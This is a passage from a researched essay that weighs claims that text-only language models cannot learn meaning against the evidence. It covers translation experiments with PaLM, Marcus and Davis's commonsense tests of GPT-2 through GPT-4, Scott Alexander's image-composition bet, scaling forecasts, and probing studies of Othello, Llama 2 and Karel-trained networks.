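It is easier to judge Bender and Koller's view that a model could learn from unit tests only if its developer had equipped it to interpret them. Code Llama's developers trained it to predict the next token, without equipping it to interpret unit tests, and it still learned to predict many program outputs, as Julian Michael had argued a model could. The scores can't show whether the models learned from unit tests or from the tutorials and manuals, but in either case they didn't need to be specially equipped.

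If ordinary code counts as more than form because it contains tests, then so does ordinary English, in which people constantly report what happened after someone did something. Bender and Koller can keep the octopus argument by excluding all such text, but then it no longer applies to any model that developers build.

### Translation without translations

Translation is the only task for which Bender and Koller said what result would count against their argument. Unsupervised programs, which learn from separate texts in each language, would have to become as accurate as supervised ones, which learn from parallel text (sentences paired with their translations).

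The condition is well chosen because a program that has seen millions of sentence pairs can learn which strings go together without needing to connect them to the world. Without pairs, the two languages have little in common except what people use them to talk about. A program that still matched them correctly would have found a pattern in each language separately that reflects the same world.

Unsupervised translation programs had not met the condition when the octopus paper appeared. On a standard test from English into French, MASS, a leading unsupervised system from 2019, scored 37.5 on BLEU, which rates how closely a translation's wording matches a human one from 0 to 100. The best supervised system scored 45.6. English and French are also an easy pair. In *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?* (2020), Marchisio, Duh and Koehn found that quality fell quickly when the texts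 in the two languages came from different fields or the languages used different scripts. Results were very poor for languages with little written material. These findings make sense if the method depends on finding the same patterns in both sets of texts, since Nepali sermons and English football reports, for example, have few patterns in common.

Large language models then seemed to do what the specialised programs could not. They translated well, especially into English, although nobody had deliberately given them sentence pairs. The best-studied case is Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) looked for translations included by accident in PaLM's 780 billion tokens of training text.

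They first used a program that labels the language of each word to find documents, or fragments of documents, that mixed English with one of 44 other languages. These made up 1.4% of the total. A second program compared the sentences in each one and picked out pairs that meant nearly the same thing. It found more than 30 million translated pairs, with at least one in 0.34% of all the documents and fragments. Each of the 44 languages had thousands of pairs, and the most common had over a million each. The true number must be higher, because the search ignored single words and phrases, and translations that didn't involve English.

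Briakou and colleagues also read a sample of 100 mixed English and French texts. About a fifth contained real translations. More than half had nothing to do with translation: the two languages shared a web page, an English text cited a French title, or people switched languages in conversation. To check the quality of the translation pairs their search had found, the researchers used 3.3 million of them to train an ordinary French-to-English translation program from scratch. It scored 37.3 BLEU, nearly the same as the 38.1 it reached with an equal number of pairs from a collection made for the purpose. PaLM's training data therefore included decent material for learning to translate French, although no one had intended it to.

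Some of these texts labelled the translation in its own language, with "Français:" before the French version. When the researchers used such labels in their prompts instead of "French:", PaLM's translations out of English improved greatly, mainly because it wrote in the requested language 97% of the time, up from 69%. As with GPT-3's arithmetic, an unsuitable prompt had hidden much of what the model could do.

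The presence of translations in PaLM's training text doesn't prove that PaLM needed them. Briakou and colleagues therefore trained smaller models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on samples of that text. They removed one kind of material after another, each time adding other text to keep the total the same. The table gives the average BLEU scores for translating from French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, with no examples in the prompt.

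| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Same mixture as PaLM | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| No detected translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| No detected mixed-language text at all | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only, as far as the tools could tell | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Texts with translations made up only 0.5% of the training material, but removing them cut the smaller model's score by more than half. The larger model's score fell by less than two points, or by three points when the prompt included five solved examples. The translations therefore still helped the larger model, but most of its ability evidently did not depend on the ones the search had found.

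The last row is a reason not to read too much into this, since a model that had supposedly read only English should hardly be able to translate Italian. Briakou and colleagues found that it managed only with languages in the Latin script. Their two suggested explanations are that the tools probably missed some foreign text and that these languages share many similar words with English. If the tools missed that much when the aim was to remove everything foreign, they surely missed some translations in the other conditions too.

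The 8-billion-parameter model trained without mixed-language text scores within two points of the same model trained with it. Bender and Koller said this sort of result would seem to contradict them. But both versions were mediocre translators. PaLM averaged 40.6 on the same four languages with five examples, and a French-to-English program trained on 40 million sentence pairs scored 42.0. Nobody has retrained PaLM without translations, so it is unknown whether a model of its size could translate that well without them. The trend from the smaller model to the larger one suggests that translations matter less as models grow, but two sizes are too few to extrapolate from, and the larger model was probably undertrained.

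PaLM had read millions of translations, so its skill is not a counterexample. The removal experiment suggests that there may be one but does not provide it. If a model is shown to translate well without having seen translations, Bender and Koller can still reply that accurate translation does not require understanding. That reply would defend their conclusion about meaning, but not the broader expectation that a learner needs a link to the world to do well at such tasks.

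| Task | What the octopus paper predicted | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing "Three plus five equals" | No text-only model can do it | GPT-3 added two-digit numbers without error in 2020, and several later text-only models are nearly perfect on simple sums | Wrong, though some models lack a general method for long numbers |
| Advising someone who faces a bear | A learner that has had only form will be no help | ChatGPT gives the usual safety advice, but it has had post-training and the advice is all over the web | Doubtful for familiar emergencies, untested for new ones |
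| Predicting a program's output | Impossible from code alone; unit tests help only a learner equipped to interpret them | Models trained to predict text get many outputs right, but that text shows what programs do | Untested in the strict form; wrong about the special equipment |
| Translating without parallel text | Matching supervised systems would seem to contradict the paper | Specialised systems fell short, and PaLM had read over 30 million translated pairs | Condition not met, but an 8-billion-parameter model lost little when most translations were removed |

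## Did larger models fix the failures of common sense that critics listed?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus started his critique from GPT-2's mistakes, while Bender and Koller used them to illustrate an argument they had already made on other grounds. In January 2020 Marcus typed the openings of everyday situations into GPT-2 and published its continuations. Scott Alexander's blog post *My Bet* (2022) quotes nine of them and argues that larger models would stop making such errors. In these continuations, two trophies on a table plus another made five, keys left at a pub were in "a little tower in England somewhere", and a person who grew up in Hamburg spoke fluent English.

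Marcus took this as evidence against the philosopher John Locke's idea that the mind begins as a blank slate and learns everything from experience. He wrote that engineers had given a blank-slate system vast amounts of text and computing power, and that its knowledge was still "superficial and unreliable". He called GPT-2 a clear sign that it was time to invest in other approaches.

Marcus's position is far from Bender and Koller's octopus argument. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), he says that language models are inherently weak at understanding the physical and psychological world "unless hybridized with symbolic systems", meaning programs that apply explicit rules to symbols. Bender and Koller think the models lack a link to the world, which paired photographs could help to supply but logical rules could not. Marcus expects the rules to help and has no particular faith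 in photographs. Harnad attributed very similar blunders to a lack of grounding in 1990, so the same mistake can support either diagnosis. Marcus's forecasts are worth scoring, but they don't count for or against the claim that form alone gives no access to meaning.

### The 157 tests of GPT-3

GPT-3 came out a few months later and, according to Alexander, solved many of the problems Marcus had found in GPT-2. Marcus was unimpressed. OpenAI would not give him or Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, access to the model, so a researcher named Douglas Summers-Stay ran their prompts in August 2020. Marcus and Davis (2020) presented some of the worst answers in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article in MIT Technology Review. In one, a thirsty person with a cold drinks cranberry juice that has a teaspoon of grape juice in it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a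 dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 suggested cutting the door in half with a table saw and removing the top half.

In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020), Marcus and Davis list all 157 of their tests and grade 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. The tests came from about 80 different prompts, nearly all of which they tried at two settings, one where GPT-3 always produced the most probable continuation and one that added some randomness.

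Marcus and Davis rightly call their own totals "essentially meaningless". They wrote the prompts to be hard. They also tried each one first on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded those the game handled sensibly, without counting them. The 45% success rate is therefore very weak evidence of how often GPT-3 would have answered ordinary questions correctly.

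The individual answers are more informative than the totals, because GPT-3 was still a text-only model. It made mistakes that no adult would make, but it also handled many prompts chosen to make it fail. When a character stirred hot coffee with a pen, GPT-3 wrote that the pen started to melt. When a character needed flour from under a sack of potatoes, GPT-3 wrote that the character had to move the potatoes, which were heavy, and look for a friend to help.

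### The same prompts in 2022 and 2023

In June 2022 Alexander gave Marcus's nine GPT-2 prompts to what he described as an advanced version of GPT-3. It got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly one marks. It now gave the correct number of trophies, three, and its answer to another prompt was that a person who drank hydrochloric acid by the bottle would probably die. But it wrongly gave a third of a litre as the amount of water left in a bottle that had broken and lost all its water. Alexander also tried a similar example alongside each prompt to check whether OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand, and found no sign that it had.

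He defends some of the wrong answers. The new model completed "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish". That is an odd deduction but a sensible guess about what people write, since someone from New Jersey would hardly bother to mention being fluent in English. When he asked instead for such a person's most likely first language, the model wrote "English".

Alexander then tried six of the prompts that GPT-3 had failed in 2020 and scored the new model 4.5 out of six. Its correct answers included taking the legs off the dining table and locating clothes at the dry cleaner's where they had been left. He gave half a mark for its answer about a lawyer who finds a stain on his suit and goes to court in a bathing suit. In that answer, the bathing suit was improper but the court might be lenient.

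Marcus and Davis objected that retesting only a model's failures can reveal improvement but not deterioration. This bias is quite large. If a model had a 50% chance of getting any prompt right and never improved, a retest of six of its failures would still show at least four correct answers about a third of the time.

Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, reran the whole collection of prompts, now 80, using one setting on a version of GPT-3 called text-davinci-002. They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The success rate rose from 45% to 50%, a difference small enough to be chance. Some answers also got worse. Given a prompt in which six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020, but the new version answered five.

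The grades are hard to compare, though. In one 2020 test, a character stirred lemonade with a paper napkin, the napkin disintegrated, and the character "had to use my fingers to get the sugar off my hands". Marcus and Davis marked this a success. In 2022 the napkin fell apart and got all over the character's shirt, and they marked it a failure. They also failed an answer that told a diner with no spoon to ask the waiter for one, because it also suggested a fork or a straw. The newer model tended to add advice like this, which gave it more chances to make mistakes. Davis and Marcus say that the 2022 answers were less bizarre and stayed on topic better, so their tally probably understates the improvement.

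Alexander credited the improvement to size, a claim he also made in the full title of his post. But Marcus identifies the newer model as InstructGPT, OpenAI's name for post-trained versions of GPT-3. If he is right, the retests compare a text-only model with a post-trained one, and human feedback may explain as much of the gains as size does. The earlier comparison of GPT-2 with the original GPT-3 is better evidence of the effect of size, because neither model had any post-training.

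Some people suspected that GPT-3 had improved because OpenAI was manipulating its answers. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) describes a question about a supposed correlation between Donald Trump's tweets and events in other countries. GPT-3 had once invented a different absurd story each time it was asked, but by March 2022 it gave the same sensible reply every time, that there was no known reason for the correlation.

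In 2023 *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 answered both of Alexander's sets of prompts correctly when told to complete each prompt in 50 words or less. In April 2023 another user had a friend put a collection of trick questions to GPT-4. *ChatGPT 4 solved all the gotcha problems I posed* reported that it got every one right, while the previous version had got most of them wrong. The questions in both tests were already public, so GPT-4 may have done better because it had seen them in training.

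GPT-4 had weaknesses of its own. xcorr's *Does GPT-4 have common sense?* (2023) tested it on picking the odd one out of three things. Given an aardvark, a branch and an outlet, it picked the aardvark because the other two are inanimate. The tester wanted the outlet, since the aardvark and the branch are both living things. GPT-4's answer seems defensible, but the tester also found it inconsistent on the task as a whole.

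In June 2022, before GPT-4 existed, Marcus offered to bet that if OpenAI gave him and Davis unrestricted access to it, they would find "lots of examples" of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. He would very likely have won, but mostly because the terms set no limit on the number of attempts and no minimum failure rate. He could have won even if the model was right 99 times in 100. Rerunning all 80 prompts would have been more informative, since that set has scores from two earlier dates. Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists later work on mathematics, science, verse and images, but no further run of those prompts.

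### LeCun's table

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a forecast much closer to the octopus argument. In 2022 he said that text would never teach a model that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table.

LeCun explains his reasoning in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*. Babies can hardly act on the world in their first months, so they must learn how it works mostly by watching. A teenager learning to drive beside a cliff already knows what will happen if the car turns towards the edge. A system without that background knowledge would have to go over the cliff thousands of times to learn this. LeCun hoped that machines could acquire the knowledge by predicting what happens next in videos. He disagrees with Marcus about the remedy, because he rejects the idea that human designers must build the knowledge in and is happy to call intelligence "just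 statistics" of a particular kind.

The remark about the table is a good scored prediction. It specifies a kind of system and an observable task, it follows from the premise that text lacks the necessary information, and the word "never" rules out the excuse that the models were too small. The premise is the weak part. People may rarely write that a cup moves with the table under it, but they do write about waiters carrying trays, passengers sleeping on trains, and the trick of whipping away a tablecloth while leaving behind the plates, which would normally move with it. A model could learn a general rule from such passages and apply it to the table.

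Present-day chatbots answer LeCun's question easily, but they have also had post-training and have usually been trained on images, and LeCun's remark is now itself a text that explains the fact. Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of the example on a text-only model. The prediction still looks wrong, because it requires that no amount of indirect description would be enough, and the text-only GPT-3 could already infer that the potatoes had to come off the flour.

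LeCun has since made the point more broadly. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* records him arguing in 2024 that models of this type lack, among other things, the capacity to understand the physical world. His company, AMI Labs, aims to do work such as controlling industrial processes and robots. Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, describes these as settings where text is often only "the interface around the work". Text may well be poor preparation for running a factory, but a model could fail at that and still answer every question about tables. LeCun's broader claim could therefore be true even if his earlier, narrower forecast was wrong.

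### The bet on image composition

The most carefully recorded forecast in this dispute began as an argument in the comments on a blog. DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2022, made attractive pictures but muddled instructions such as a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right. Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of this problem, probably within "a few months of future research".

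A reader called Vitor disagreed, arguing that these systems could not "understand semantics in ways requiring an actual internal world model" (quoted in Alexander, *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, 2025). Vitor thought language models had the same fault and did well only when the request was vague, as with poetry. GPT-3's perfect score on two-digit addition had already contradicted this in 2020. Vitor thought a true solution was "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building a machine with general human intelligence, and offered to bet on it.

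They agreed on five pictures:

- in stained glass, a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder, and a key in the raven's mouth
- in oils, a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space who is holding a fox with lipstick on
- in pixel art, a farmer standing in a cathedral with a red basketball

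On 1 June 2025 Alexander would choose the best image generator available and make ten images from each of the five prompts. He would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, at least one image was correct in every detail. Gwern, who wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis*, would settle any disagreement. Since some generators refused to draw people, the prompts could use robots instead.

In June 2022 DALL-E 2 failed all five prompts. It usually drew the right things but combined them in the most ordinary way, for example by putting the lipstick on the astronaut instead of the fox. Three months later Google's Imagen produced better pictures, and Alexander announced that he had won on the cat, the llama and the basketball. His readers objected, and raters at Surge AI, a company whose staff rate the output of AI models, accepted only the cat. The llama had no real bell on its tail. In the basketball pictures,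 the farmer was not recognisable as one, the cathedral was doubtful, and most of the balls were orange. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait.

| Date | Image generator | Correct | Which ones | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | None | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 | Cat | Surge AI, after Alexander had claimed 3 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Cat, farmer | Surge AI |
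| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Cat, farmer, llama | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | All | Gwern |

Surge AI applied a strict standard in the January 2024 round. Five raters judged ten images per prompt from DALL-E 3 and ten from Midjourney, a rival generator that failed every prompt. Two of DALL-E 3's astronaut pictures came close to passing, so the company asked people who had not seen the prompt to describe them. One said the fox was floating in front of the astronaut, and another mistook the lipstick for a cherry popping out of the fox's mouth, so both pictures failed. Users of prediction markets had put the chance of a win for Alexander that year at 62%, and some of them were furious.

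By December 2024 Alexander thought that Imagen 3 had got three of the five scenes right, but he couldn't get an independent verdict, so he let the bet continue to its end date. GPT-4o then got all five right on the first try. Gwern ruled that Alexander had "clearly won", and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

One good image in ten is a low standard. A generator that got a scene right only 7% of the time would have an even chance of meeting it for that scene, and DALL-E 3 passed the farmer prompt with two good images out of ten. The final result, five scenes in a row right on the first try, is much stronger than the terms required. A generator that was right about half the time would achieve that only about once in 32 attempts.

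Image generators learn from pictures paired with text, a kind of data that Bender and Koller expressly excluded from their argument, so the result has no bearing on what a text-only model can learn. It does bear on Vitor's objection, which claimed that these scenes require an internal world model and that systems like DALL-E could not have one. After June 2025, at least one of those claims must be false for these scenes, unless GPT-4o had already seen suitable answers in training. The pictures alone can't show which explanation is right.

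### Marcus's reply

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), Marcus accepts that Alexander won the bet. He objects to the word "master" in the first line of Alexander's post, which says the bet was about whether AI would master image compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly out of specified parts. Marcus says that five prompts can't establish mastery, and that these five had been public for three years. A company can train a model on any known problem without finding a general solution.

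Marcus then asked GPT-4o for a picture of five characters on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had both arms, the bear had two heads, and the bicycle had one wheel. He says he found half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour.

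Alexander had also found this limit. His harder prompt gave the fox lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven with a key, and GPT-4o could not get it quite right. He compares this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, but admits the comparison is awkward because the prompt stays available to the model throughout.

Memorisation doesn't explain everything in Marcus's own results. He reports that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, which was not one of the five prompts in the bet. It had evidently learned something about placing objects that carried over to a new scene. Its failures on the stage mostly involved things with the wrong number of parts. In *Don't Ride This Bike!*, Marcus and Davis (2024) had already noted that confusions about how objects relate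 to one another had become rarer by October 2022, while mistakes about the parts of objects had improved much less. Pictures of a cat in a hat are common, but almost every photograph of a dog shows one with four legs or fewer. Saying that the models get parts wrong is a narrower and more useful criticism than saying that they lack compositionality.

Alexander and Marcus disagree partly about what a world model is. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022), Alexander suspects that people have one only in a loose sense, much as they have the utility functions that economists ascribe to them. He sees understanding as matching deeper patterns, so he expects errors to become steadily rarer. Marcus thinks that a distinct ingredient is missing and that without it new errors will always be easy to find.

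Marcus predicted that, because of limits inherent in large language models, counterexamples of this kind "will still be easy to find at the end of 2027". The date is clear, but "easy" needs a definition. One standard would be the rate at which Marcus found them, half a dozen in an hour, if other people chose the prompts and everyone counted successes as well as failures. A fixed set of prompts would be better. Davis (2025), in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, describes one such procedure, with 17 older prompts and three chances to get each one right.

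The forecast has a year to run, and the evidence from 2026 is slight. In *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, Keleher asked a newer OpenAI generator to remove a particular leg from a spider. It removed a different one. Further attempts produced a spider with five legs and a piece of the unwanted leg floating in space. Keleher still rated it the closest any generator had come. One person's test can't settle the matter, but this is the same sort of failure as the five-legged dog, and it was easy to find.

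### How the believers in scaling did

Alexander won his bet, but later than he had expected. He had thought DALL-E 2's problems would go away in a few months, but apart from the claim he withdrew, he did not count any generator as reaching three out of five until two and a half years later. In June 2022 he also predicted that OpenAI would release a DALL-E 3 in "a year or two" that was much bigger, otherwise basically the same, and able to solve all of these problems. DALL-E 3 arrived within that period, in October 2023, but managed only two of the five prompts. His eventual win also does not show that size was the cause, because the terms of the bet covered only the pictures, not how the generator was built.

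One of his older forecasts was less accurate. Vitor reminded him that in 2020 he had expected models with 100 trillion parameters by about 2022. PaLM, one of the largest models of 2022, had 540 billion, so his forecast was too high by a factor of nearly 200.

Gwern's record is also mixed. *The Scaling Hypothesis* argues that neural networks will show increasingly sophisticated behaviour if engineers simply make them larger and train them on more data. Gwern admits that GPT-3 was a surprise, having expected the gains from size to be tailing off by 100 billion parameters, but predicts that they will continue. Gwern was right about the broad direction, which most experts at the time did not expect.

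The more specific forecasts are harder to mark. Gwern thought that WinoGrande, a common-sense test in which the model has to decide which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence, "would fall" by 10 trillion parameters. But the essay sets no pass mark, and the leading companies have since stopped publishing the sizes of their models. There is also a numerical estimate based on OpenAI's formula for how a model's average prediction error, or loss, depends on the computing power C used in training:

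loss ≈ 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

C is measured in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day's work at 10¹⁵ calculations per second. GPT-3 used 3,640 of them, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.73. With a thousand times as much computation, it gives 1.24. Gwern adds that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss of 3.3 and wonders what another 30% reduction would bring. But the 3.3 was calculated with base-2 logarithms, and OpenAI's formula appears to use natural logarithms. In matching units, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the improvement was closer to a quarter than a half.

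A lower loss doesn't show which abilities a model will gain. Gwern admits this, answering "I don't know" to the question of what larger models would learn. That answer is in tension with the essay's complaint that establishment experts never make numerical predictions that could prove them wrong.

Gwern was least successful at predicting what people would do. He thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach because of GPT-3, "much less kick off an 'arms race'", and wrote that Google's laboratories lacked the vision to compete. By 2022, Google had trained PaLM, which was three times the size of GPT-3. Elsewhere in the essay, Gwern asked whether GPT-3 might start a race towards models a hundred times larger that combine text, video and learning from rewards, though he said the idea would seem far-fetched in 2020. An editor's note from October 2025 says that this is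 roughly what happened.

### A sceptic who used every model

The blogger nostalgebraist, who had followed language models closely and read tens of thousands of their outputs, expected much less from larger ones. In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), nostalgebraist agrees that more computing power and data would keep reducing the loss, and that a model which predicted text perfectly would have a large share of all human abilities, but doubts that those abilities would arrive quickly. If the ones that matter come only with the last tiny reductions in loss, a model a thousand times larger might be hardly any smarter.

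On this view, larger models mostly made existing abilities more reliable. GPT-3 could write for longer than GPT-2 before it produced nonsense, but the nonsense was just as bad. In one sample, GPT-3's summary of a Harry Potter film had Dumbledore die and later turn up alive in the hospital wing, then broke off into a cheerful film review. Nostalgebraist predicted that GPT-4 would still make such mistakes, though a little less often. This was a safe forecast because a single muddled story would confirm it.

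Other critics made bolder predictions. They expected future models to be "highly impactful, but banal" and not smart in any way that GPT-3 was not. They also predicted that the models would remain weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities, and that "little will come of it."

When nostalgebraist published the draft in November 2021, they no longer fully endorsed all of it and had added corrections. In the original text, from July 2021, they wrote that abilities grow gradually with model size and that arithmetic was the only exception they knew of. In one correction, they acknowledged overlooking BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests whose early results, from May 2021, had already shown some abilities appearing quite suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

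Another pseudonymous writer, janus, replied by explaining how smooth underlying improvement could produce such a jump. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task about three times in 100,000 attempts. At 99% it will succeed 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90% of the time. The model has only become more reliable at each step, which is all nostalgebraist expected, but it has gone from useless to useful for anyone who needs the whole task done. nostalgebraist had not thought of this argument and accepted that it might explain the jump in arithmetic.

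The same calculation undermines the forecast about abstract reasoning, because a proof or a long program is a task of this kind. In 2025 Alexander cited the mathematician Terence Tao, who had compared working with an AI model to advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent" graduate student, and the models have improved greatly since then. The forecast that "little will come of it" was wrong about AI, but it is harder to judge as a claim about what size alone would do for a model that only predicts text, because the models that became good at mathematics had also had a lot of post-training.

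## Do models trained on sequences form internal models of what the sequences describe?

Alexander's bet did not settle whether GPT-4o has an internal world model. Correct answers in text don't settle it either, since a shortcut may also produce them. Researchers therefore also have to look inside the network to test the 2021 claim by Bender and colleagues that a language model's output is not grounded in "any model of the world".

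An internal representation counts as a world model only if it matches the structure of the situation and the network uses it. Most experiments use a small artificial world, such as a board game or a street map, because the experimenters can then work out its true state after every token. The networks are usually much smaller than a chatbot and learn only by predicting the next token. Like the octopus, they receive only messages about a world they cannot observe.

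### Reading and editing a network's internal state

As a network processes text, each of its layers changes the vectors that stand for the tokens. Researchers call the numbers in these vectors activations. Probing tests whether the activations contain a particular piece of information:

1. Run the trained network on many sequences and record its activations after each token.
2. Label each recording with the fact of interest, such as whether a square on a game board is empty.
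3. Train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the activations. The network itself does not change.
4. Test the probe on new recordings, and compare it with a probe for a network of the same design that has had no training.

The comparison is necessary because even a random network passes on some information about its input.

The simplest probe is linear, meaning it only multiplies the activations by fixed weights and adds the results. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) points out that linear probes have little capacity to fit complex functions, so their success suggests that the network has already organised the information in a simple way. A more powerful probe could learn the rules of a game and reconstruct the board itself, even if the activations held only a copy of the moves.

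A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe detects. To test this, researchers edit the activations so that the probe reads a different state, then let the network finish its calculation. If the output now fits the edited state, the network was using that information. Random edits of the same size make a good control, since any large disturbance will change the output somehow.

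### Othello from lists of moves

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A record of a game lists only the squares played, so working out a disc's current colour means applying the rules to every move since it was placed.

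Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network on 20 million such lists, in which the moves were random but legal. The network never received the rules, a board, or any hint that C4 and C5 are neighbours. In new games, the move it rated most probable was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, they removed from the training data every game that began with one particular move of the four possible openings. The error rate on games the network could not have seen was still 0.02%.

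They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the 27% it got wrong on an untrained network. But a slightly more complex, two-layer probe got only 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

For the editing test, Li and colleagues took 1,000 partial games and changed the network's activations until the probe read a different colour on one square. They had to repeat the edit in successive layers, because the network otherwise partly undid it. For an altered board with n legal moves, they took the network's n most probable moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The network averaged 0.12 mistakes with the edit, compared with 2.68 without it. The average also fell, from 2.59 to 0.06, on another 1,000 boards that can never arise in legal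 play, so the network could not have taken the right moves from a memorised game.

The linear probe failed because the researchers had trained it to classify discs as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead used a linear probe on the same network to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and it was correct for 99.6% of squares. The network represents discs as "mine" or "yours". Because these labels swap colours every turn, a linear probe, which computes a fixed weighted sum of activations, cannot recover black and white. Nanda and colleagues could also change a disc's owner in the network's representation by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer, which reduced the average number of mistakes from 2.72 to 0.10. A failed probe may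 therefore only mean that the network encodes the information in a different form from the one tested.

This network has a world model by the definition above, because its internal board matches the real one and it uses that board to choose moves. This refutes the claim that a system trained only on form cannot have any model of what the form describes. It doesn't show that the network's tokens refer to anything. A network trained on a different game with exactly the same structure would have the same activations, just as the word counts in the cutlery example could describe nuts and bolts.

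Later work found similar results in other models. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) tested seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that they all learned the layout of the Othello board. According to *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), researchers have made the same argument about networks trained on chess games.

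The internal board does not explain everything the Othello network does, though. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. A simpler rule may be enough when few empty squares are left, because most of them are legal moves. But editing the internal board still changed the network's moves late in the game, so the network seems to use both the board and a simpler rule.

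### Places and dates in Llama 2

Board games are a long way from ordinary text. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for geography and history in the base versions of Llama 2, which have had no post-training. They entered names of places and of things with known dates, and recorded the activations on the last token of each name. They then fitted a linear probe with weights W by minimising

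‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²,

where each row of A holds the activations for one name and the matching row of Y holds its latitude and longitude, or its date. The second term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit the training names by coincidence. The probe could place new names in roughly the right positions, so a recognisable map of the world emerged.

Unsurprisingly, text contains this information, since people mention nearby towns together and write about who lived when. But a single set of weights works for new towns, which suggests that Llama 2 arranges towns in a common layout rather than storing each town's location as an isolated fact.

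A critic can fairly reply that the researchers supplied the coordinates. The probe is what connects a direction in Llama 2's activations to north, much as the octopus needed someone to show it what light and dark were. The probes are evidence that the model has a representation of location that matches the world, but a separate test is needed to show that the model uses it when asked which of two cities is further east.

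### Robot programs

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) studies a language model trained on programs that control a robot in an 8×8 grid. The robot can move, turn, and pick up or put down markers. The programs are written in a small part of Karel, a language for teaching beginners. Each training example consisted of five pairs of grids, showing the world before and after, followed by a program of six to ten commands that turned the first grid of each pair into the second. The training text never included the positions the robot passed through on the way.

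The model was given five new pairs of grids and had to write a program that worked for all of them. For the first half of training, it was right about 10% of the time, and at one stage it wrote the same nine commands whatever the task. In the third quarter of training, its programs became much more varied, but only 25% worked. In the last quarter, its success rate rose to 92.4%.

Jin and Rinard recorded the activations as the model wrote each command, and trained probes to read from them where the robot would be at that point, which way it would be facing, and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. The probes' accuracy rose along with the model's success rate. But the model might only have stored the commands so far, and the probe might have learned what they do and computed the robot's position from them.

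To test this, Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the commands and trained new probes on the same activations. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swapped meanings. In another, most commands took on the meaning of an unrelated one, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward. If the activations held only a list of the commands, they would be equally useful under any of these meanings and the new probes should do as well as the old ones, but the new probes did worse.

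| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | Commands scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The swap makes little difference because, if there are no obstacles, the robot follows a mirror image of its real path. Scrambling the commands lowers the one-layer probe's score by 12 points but the two-layer probe's by only six, which suggests that the stronger probe computes more of the answer itself. The model's activations evidently contain more than a list of commands, but part of the 82% comes from the probe's own computation.

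Jin and Rinard also report that the activations predict states the robot has not yet reached, which they take as a hint of something like intent. This evidence is weaker. Two commands ahead, the best probe was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 75.6% for a baseline that assumes nothing will change. One command ahead, no probe beat the baseline.

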